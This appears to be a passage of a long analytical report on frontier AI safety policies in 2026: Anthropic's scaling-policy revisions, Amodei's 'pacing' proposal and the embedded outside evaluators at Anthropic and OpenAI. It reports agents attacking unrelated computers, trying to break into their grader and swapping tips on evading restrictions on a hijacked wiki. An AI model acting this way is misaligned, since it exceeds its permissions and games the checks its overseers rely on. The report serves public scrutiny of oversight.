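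Google DeepMind's commitment was more flexible from the start. In its 2024 framework, which the Carnegie Endowment quotes, the company wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Those protocols could include more precise tests, so a worrying result might lead only to further testing. The framework also let the company choose safeguards case by case, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had tied particular safeguards to particular levels. Of the three companies, Anthropic had made the most specific promise about training.

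### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, kept the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it dropped the fixed sixfold buffer and allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three. Signs of self-sufficiency would lead to more tests and faster preparation, rather than automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

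Anthropic had practical reasons for some of this. It had found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. It had also missed a deadline once, by three days, and some tests had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that none of these lapses had made its models appreciably more dangerous. It deserves some credit for disclosing them, but it was again assessing its own conduct.

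The 2025 changes are harder to defend because of their timing. The original policy required Anthropic to define tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped this requirement, explaining that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that a bioweapon attack was more likely to result from a technique that let many users bypass the model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights.

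Later that month the company released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that it was the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had the protections ready, so it did not pause. This is how the policy was supposed to work, since the threat of a pause was meant to get the safeguards built in time. But the company had lowered part of the standard shortly before having to meet it. Both of Anthropic's explanations may be sound, though an outside judge would have made them easier to believe.

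Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, repeated the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. It lasted another nine months.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. The two standards can differ widely, as they do for models that could help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, create new biological weapons. Anthropic thought the industry would probably need security for these models at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American think tank. Anthropic itself promised protections at least as strong as those it already had under ASL-3.

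Anthropic retained its promises to delay in two situations, both involving its competitors. A third situation calls for effort but not necessarily delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
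| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments for safety | To delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it |

The table omits the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic would not have to delay anything in that case. The threshold is also much higher than before. A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Under the old policy, a model that seriously helped an amateur make a weapon could have been enough to stop training. Anthropic still promised to maintain its protections against such misuse, but it no longer promised to stop training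 if they fell short.

In exchange, the company offered to show more of its reasoning. Every three to six months it would publish a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones, explaining whether it thought their benefits justified the risks. If its case for going ahead relied heavily on the dangers other developers posed anyway, the board and the Trust would have to approve it. Anthropic would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it would grade itself on. The roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one goal, developing a better way to attack its own safeguards, almost three months early.

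Outside reviewers gained a more definite role than in 2023. They would have no financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete Risk Report, and be free to publish criticism without confidential details. But Anthropic guaranteed such a review only when a report covered a highly capable model and left out information readers would need to judge the risk. By then the model would already exist and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have made their decision, so the reviewers could not hold up a training run.

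The company has revised the policy several times since. From late April 2026 the Trust could ask for an external review and had to approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to pick friendly reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, also defines dramatic acceleration more strictly. If AI progress normally amounted to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, the rate would have to reach about 81-fold a year, and automated research would have to be a plausible cause. A model could also qualify if it were able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

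Version 3.4 also includes a reassurance that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company later delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. But under this wording, Anthropic could consider a pause carefully, decide against it, and still have kept its word.

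### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also fall behind, and could no longer do safety research on the best models or much influence others. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

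According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a terrorist whom Anthropic turns away can use the rival's model instead, so a pause achieves little. But a rival's carelessness does not make Anthropic's weights harder to steal or a model with unintended goals safer to train. For these dangers, each additional company with inadequate safeguards adds another place where a disaster can start.

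Anthropic had made a similar point in a footnote to the 2023 policy. It refused to count other companies' models when judging how much risk its own added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It also foresaw that a reckless competitor might force it to loosen the rules, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. It would then consult governments and explain its reasons publicly, as far as it could. By 2026, Anthropic considered ordinary competition a sufficient reason to loosen the rules.

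Any developer can use the same argument, and each is likely to think itself more careful than the rest. If they all accept it, none will pause, and each developer's prediction that the others wouldn't pause will come true. Anthropic responds by promising to match competitors who can demonstrate strong safeguards. This gives a rival some reason to go first, but the rival would have to trust Anthropic's judgement of what counts as strong evidence. The policy also recommends that third parties, ideally with legal authority, decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough, which would solve the problem better than any promise Anthropic could make alone.

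### A broken promise or an early draft

Many critics thought Anthropic had gone back on its word. TIME reported the change under the headline "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge", as recorded in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He still expected the new policy to have some influence on the company, but thought its fundamental principle was flexibility.

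Anthropic can reply that it never promised to leave the policy unchanged, since the first version includes a procedure for changing it and the company called it a living document. But in 2023 it also said it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. Someone who read that and went to work for Anthropic could not reasonably have expected the pause to disappear. Anthropic now gives competition as its reason for withdrawing the pledge, but the pledge mattered most when there was competition, because a company without competitors hardly needs a pledge to make it pause.

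GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* offers a qualified defence of the withdrawal, arguing that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a commitment it would not follow. A false promise can do harm, because governments may put off regulation if they believe that companies will stop by themselves. This is a reason to admit that a promise has become unworkable, but it does not excuse making the promise, or repeating it in May 2025, when competition was already fierce.

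Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea behind these policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, had explained in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment why a company might make such promises before it knew how to keep them. He called them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay its work if necessary until it does. People who expect dangerous AI next year and people who never expect it can both agree to this, since the sceptics think it will require little more than some testing. A company can also use the commitment to plan, by estimating when the ability will arrive and hiring enough security staff in time.

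Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments partly as prototypes. Companies would try out different tests and safeguards, learn which worked, and give regulators something practical to enforce. By this standard, the RSP achieved a good deal. It helped get the ASL-3 protections built, and GovAI credits policies like it with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The prototype failed on the question of what a company should do if its safeguards are late and its rivals do not wait. Like the caution OpenAI promised in February 2023, an if-then commitment is hardest to keep when a company's products are most valuable. Under Karnofsky's framework, regulators can address this by imposing the same rule on everyone, but Anthropic withdrew its promise before any regulator had done so. Anthropic also keeps the RSP separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws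 such as California's, so even the narrower promise to delay seems to remain voluntary.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would prepare a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company now thought that rules against releasing dangerous models might need to be paired with rules on the speed of research.

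## The September 2026 pledges to admit embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators would work inside the company permanently. This promise demands much less of Anthropic than the earlier one. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promised to hold back a training run until the evaluators were satisfied.

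### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, but two developments convinced him that companies now needed to slow down. One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because models were getting better at building their successors. Epoch AI's independent measurements had not yet shown this acceleration.

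The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them, all without being asked. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this when he described the danger, but he pointed out that other companies, including his own, had had similar but milder incidents. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

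The essay also came at the end of a bad week for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%.

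Pacing, as Amodei defines it, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and for third-party evaluators to confirm that they had done so. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to spend the time on four things:

- running their operations better, for example by fixing weak monitoring and leaky test environments
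- alignment research
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- better tests, since powerful models may be able to evade the existing ones.

### Three steps, one of them binding

Amodei set out a plan in three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What it would involve | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors work inside each frontier developer, with access much like an employee's | Each company, by itself |
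| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Rival companies, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China | Governments on both sides |

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, effective immediately. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

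A company could keep Anthropic's September promise in full and still train new models as fast as it liked. The slowdown itself would come from coordination, which Anthropic can't deliver alone. According to NDTV Profit, coordination might take the form of checkpoints, where a developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. Anthropic dropped a similar rule from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, but this one would apply to every developer.

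### What the evaluators would do

The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR. Amodei said they would verify that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of "not just completed ...". The Indian Express reports that they would have desks in Anthropic's offices, access badges and company laptops. They would also have mostly the same tools and permissions as the company's internal risk assessment teams. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions.

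Because the promise covers training pipelines, it goes well beyond ordinary testing before release. In a few days with a finished model, evaluators can try some dangerous questions on it but can't learn how the company made it. An embedded evaluator can look at which behaviour the company rewards during a reinforcement learning run, and whether a test environment is really closed off from the internet. Amodei described this as checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims to do.

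Reporting incidents could matter just as much. Researchers had recently discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions. Nolan writes that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode. An evaluator with access to the incident logs would have known about it and could have told the public before outsiders found it.

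Amodei gave the best argument for letting embedded evaluators publish. He wrote that Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), who grades companies on their documentation every week, read this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily a complete one. In the full title of her piece, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, she also complains that he never says to whom he would explain them.

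This is a better promise than OpenAI's February 2023 statement. It applies at once, so nobody has to argue about whether "some point" has arrived. Evaluators who were refused access could also say so in public, if their contracts let them. But the promise depends heavily on details that Amodei left to be worked out with the evaluators, such as what counts as confidential and who decides when the two sides disagree.

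### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei's precedent for embedding evaluators is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison is apt in one way, because a supervisor who is there all year sees more than what the bank prepares for a visiting inspector, including the shortcuts people take when they are busy. An AI company could likewise hide its usual practices during a week of testing, but would find it hard to hide them for a year.

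A bank supervisor, however, works for a government agency, isn't chosen by the bank, has a legal right to be there, and can report to superiors with the power to order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, which experts cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* considered a threat to the evaluators' independence.

Embedded evaluators need to publish their findings more than bank supervisors do. Bank supervisors generally keep theirs confidential, but their agency can give orders. Embedded evaluators can't, so publicity is most of their leverage, and they would lose it if a company gained control over what they published.

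A law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators, as Amodei wanted, would bring the arrangement closer to the one it is modeled on, especially if someone other than the company appointed them. Until then, evaluators are there at the company's invitation, and "supervisor" overstates their role.

### Altman's reply

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, in which he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called committing to independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". He added that OpenAI would have more to share soon.

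"We will" is much firmer than the "may be important" of 2023. But Altman gave no date, named no evaluator and did not mention training processes, incident reports or the right to publish. One could argue that "the same" covers everything Anthropic had offered, but OpenAI could answer that Altman described only employee-like access. He also said nothing about coordinating with rivals or with China, and his agreement that "we" need to pace the frontier does not commit OpenAI to slow down by any amount.

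Within days, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters, and should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing began, and companies to be able to protect sensitive information. Agreeing on scope and access in advance is sensible for a test with a beginning and an end, but it fits less easily with employee-like access, because much of the point of embedding evaluators is that they may find a problem nobody thought to include in the scope.

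Reece, a blogger who mostly prefers OpenAI's products to Anthropic's, wrote that the exchange "feels big" because the two men agree on so little. It was also a quick success for Amodei's theory of how companies improve, which he calls the Race to the Top. One company adopts a good practice, and the others copy it to avoid looking worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) describes how he encourages this. When people choose Anthropic over a rival because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the rival, and the rival almost always becomes more interested in the practice.

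thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the trick but doubts the theory. By staying at the front so that others will copy it, Anthropic also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". The pledge on evaluators is one of the better cases for Amodei's side of this argument, since copying it requires nobody to build a stronger model.

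### Watching a run and permitting one

In 2023, OpenAI suggested independent review "before starting to train future systems". An embedded evaluator, who is at the company permanently, could do much of that work by reviewing the plans for the next run before it began. They could then see whether the company followed those plans, which a reviewer who left after approving them could not do.

A review before training matters most if the company has to wait for the result, but neither company seems to have given its evaluators any say over whether a run starts. Amodei asked them to verify, report and help assess, and Altman promised them access. Amodei's definition of pacing includes time for evaluators to confirm that models are safe, which suggests waiting for their answer, but Anthropic pledged to admit the evaluators without pledging to wait.

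Later events also suggest that the embedded evaluators had no power to block a model. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law under which government agencies or authorised third parties could block dangerous models, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The proposal gives embedded evaluators a separate job, verifying safety controls. He would hardly have needed to ask for a blocking power that his own evaluators already had. Anthropic's later delay to its next model was also the company's own decision.

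An evaluator's right to publish can restrain a company only if the evaluator can use it quickly. Suppose an evaluator finds, a week before a large RL run, that the system for monitoring the agents misses half of their internet traffic. The evaluator tells the risk team, and the company may well fix the problem, since few managers want to explain later why they ignored a written warning. If the managers go ahead anyway, the evaluator can write a report, but the company checks it for trade secrets and the two sides argue over a few paragraphs. The run may have finished by the time the public reads the report.

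There are decent reasons not to give evaluators a veto. A small nonprofit that could stop the main project of several of the world's most valuable companies would have enormous power and be accountable to nobody in particular. If the same evaluator worked at competing companies and told them all to stop, the companies' lawyers would again worry about the Sherman Act. Staff might also speak less freely to someone who could cancel their work. But these are arguments for giving the veto to a public body, and no public body had it in September 2026.

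### Rivals, Washington and Beijing

Elon Musk responded, "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This differs from Amodei's proposal and would not address the dangers of a model that stays inside the company. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did its damage during an evaluation.

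Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Romero credits only Altman with a matching pledge. Outlook India wrote that Google DeepMind was not endorsing a slowdown and that Google's leadership still emphasised acceleration. Both accounts may be true, since an executive can praise a plan that his company does not intend to follow. However, the Outlook India article is not the most reliable source, because it also describes the Hugging Face attack as part of a joint project.

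The New Indian Express reports that within three days of the essay, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Yet two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord, which asks companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator. He had objected to slowing AI development, and outside evaluators don't slow it by themselves.

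In China, the state-run *Global Times* called the essay an attempt "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Romero quotes it. The part about technological barriers is fair, because Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China, stop chip smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from cheaply copying American models. The Indian Express reports his view that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. China was unlikely to welcome an offer that required it to fall further behind before negotiating.

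### First readings of the plan

The Indian Express identified China as the biggest obstacle. Amodei did not think American companies should slow down on their own while Chinese laboratories were free to advance. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, and perhaps move on to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thought a full global pause was unlikely because it would be hard to verify. Anthropic can still admit embedded evaluators whatever China does.

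The New Indian Express criticized Amodei more sharply, saying he was asking America to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. It tested his plan against a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's inputs are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

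In his essay, Amodei assumes that last situation and proposes to escape it by restricting the laggard's chips. In the model, however, the situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The newspaper therefore thought it odd that he had spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. The model is simplified and may not describe actual governments, but its result gives the evaluators another use. An independent account of an American near-disaster might persuade Chinese officials more than a warning from an American chief executive.

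The same article expressed doubt that anyone could enforce a speed limit. Amodei had cited as a precedent SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. Evaluators inside a company could at least see what its chips were doing, but they would still need an agreed way to measure progress, and they would not be embedded in Chinese laboratories.

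The podcast also discussed who would get access to the companies' internal systems. It described METR as having a "monopoly on trust", pointed to CAISI's small budget, and concluded that nothing would last without legislation. Keeping evaluators permanently at every frontier developer takes far more people than occasional testing, and METR was short of staff even for occasional tests in 2024.

Romero chose to take Amodei at his word. He knew that others had called the proposal everything from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market flotation to far too weak. But Amodei had called for safety regulation long before he had any power to impose it, and one can find flaws in the plan without questioning his honesty. Romero also thought the timing was good, because safety had become a popular concern, the hacks had made the danger real, and China was far enough behind for America to slow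 down without losing its lead. He still guessed that the plan "ain't happening", because he expected the governments to prevent it.

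## What the embedded evaluators were given

Without waiting for governments, Anthropic named its first evaluator six days after Amodei's essay, and in October it gave METR staff desks and laptops. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms vary considerably, and some fall well short of the employee-like access Amodei and Altman had promised. Neither company has announced that any evaluator can delay or stop a training run.

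### Accenture's Faculty

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty would try to make the company's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

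Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. The two firms have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and NPR says the partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to large companies. Accenture thus has a commercial interest in businesses trusting Claude, while its subsidiary assesses whether they should. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to the two firms' press releases, which did not mention the conflict.

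On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier developers do not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator accepts no payment that depends on its findings.

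Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Whether it meets the condition about payment is less clear, because the letter rules out only rewards tied to the findings. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, citing the urgency of the task, and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund would prevent any single company from punishing an evaluator by cancelling its contract, but it would not address the joint business group.

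Faculty may still be useful to Anthropic. A consultancy that installs AI in many businesses knows things about everyday use that a small nonprofit doesn't, and it can hire faster. If it finds a broken safeguard, the problem is real regardless of who pays for the review. Its conflict of interest matters more when it reports no problems, because outsiders then have to judge how hard it looked.

### Approval and redaction

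In October Reuters reported that the companies and their prospective evaluators were arguing over who controlled the reports. According to the version in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

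A right to approve a report gives a company much more control than a right to redact it, because the company can withhold approval until the evaluators soften their conclusions. With only a right to redact, it can remove particular facts but not the conclusions, which may be left with little visible support.

Redacting fairly is hard because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If an evaluator finds that a model cheats because of how its developer rewards it during a reinforcement learning run, the evaluator has to describe the reward to explain the finding, and a rival would also like to know about that reward. The companies were worried enough about leaks to discuss having their own employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers might well protect secrets, but staff would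 be less likely to speak frankly in front of them.

Evaluators had already accepted restrictive terms at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that the company could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, which seems inconsistent with what OpenAI describes as its standard practice. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

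The same two nonprofits investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also admitted that fear of deterring other companies from inviting investigators had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

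That admission matters more than any single clause in a contract, because an evaluator with full freedom to publish may still write cautiously if it hopes to be asked back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. The open letter, which had over 200 signatures by mid-October, asked for protection from retaliation as well as control over findings, but neither would stop a company from choosing a more agreeable evaluator next time.

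### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and their equipment and access largely match what Amodei had promised. The team may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

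Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR promised to describe the limits of its scope and access openly.

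In an earlier case, Anthropic made five redactions when METR (2026) reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR told readers that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers who trust METR can therefore learn from its review that nothing important is missing, which they could not tell from the redacted report alone.

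METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
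- METR, in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, so Amodei's promise of evaluators who publish without editorial control applied to only one of several organisations. But METR's agreement comes close to the pledge, and Anthropic reached it in only about a month. Excluding architecture is probably tolerable for most purposes, since an evaluator can study a model's behaviour and training without full details of its design. The exclusion would matter if a new design made the model's reasoning harder to read.

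METR is more independent than Accenture, but not completely independent. In August it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can afford to pay its own staff at Anthropic. But it has disclosed that its free usage and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. In a field this small, it would be hard to find competent evaluators with no friends at the companies.

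### METR's November finding

On 5 November METR published an outside account of progress inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR's work had begun "well before" the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The account still gives a good idea of what outsiders can learn with deep access.

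METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, figures on staff and code, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. This list comes from METR's own summary, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

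The central calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the index itself might be misleading, METR's overall uncertainty was wider than this interval, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

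The unreleased models matter a great deal to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they included three whose training runs had finished between July and October. An earlier Anthropic estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times without the newest of them. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's independent measurements had shown no recent acceleration in August. An outsider could not have settled the question by studying released products more carefully.

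METR then tried to find the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious explanation other than AI's help. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR was very uncertain about the figure. If the figure is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

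In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, an engineer might write code in an hour instead of a day, then wait a week for the experiment to finish. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though there were signs that it might soon.

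There are good reasons to be cautious about the estimate. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major shortage of data, compute or ideas that would halt the trend within 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times during the project.

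Readers cannot check much of this themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything for this project, whereas the October agreement limits redactions to narrow categories. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drove the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" and make the danger worse.

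His argument is serious, because METR's main worry was that progress might accelerate further. It is also convenient for Anthropic, whose commercial secrets and safety secrets were in this case the same information. METR could at least tell the public that it had seen information it could not publish. After comparing Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

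The finding also bears on the "highly capable" threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is two years of progress in one year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed this threshold, though this was not the report's official conclusion. Her view is reasonable given an estimate of 1.9, but METR's range extends well below and well above two, and the policy measures progress against a different period. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own view of where it stood.

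### OpenAI's four agreements

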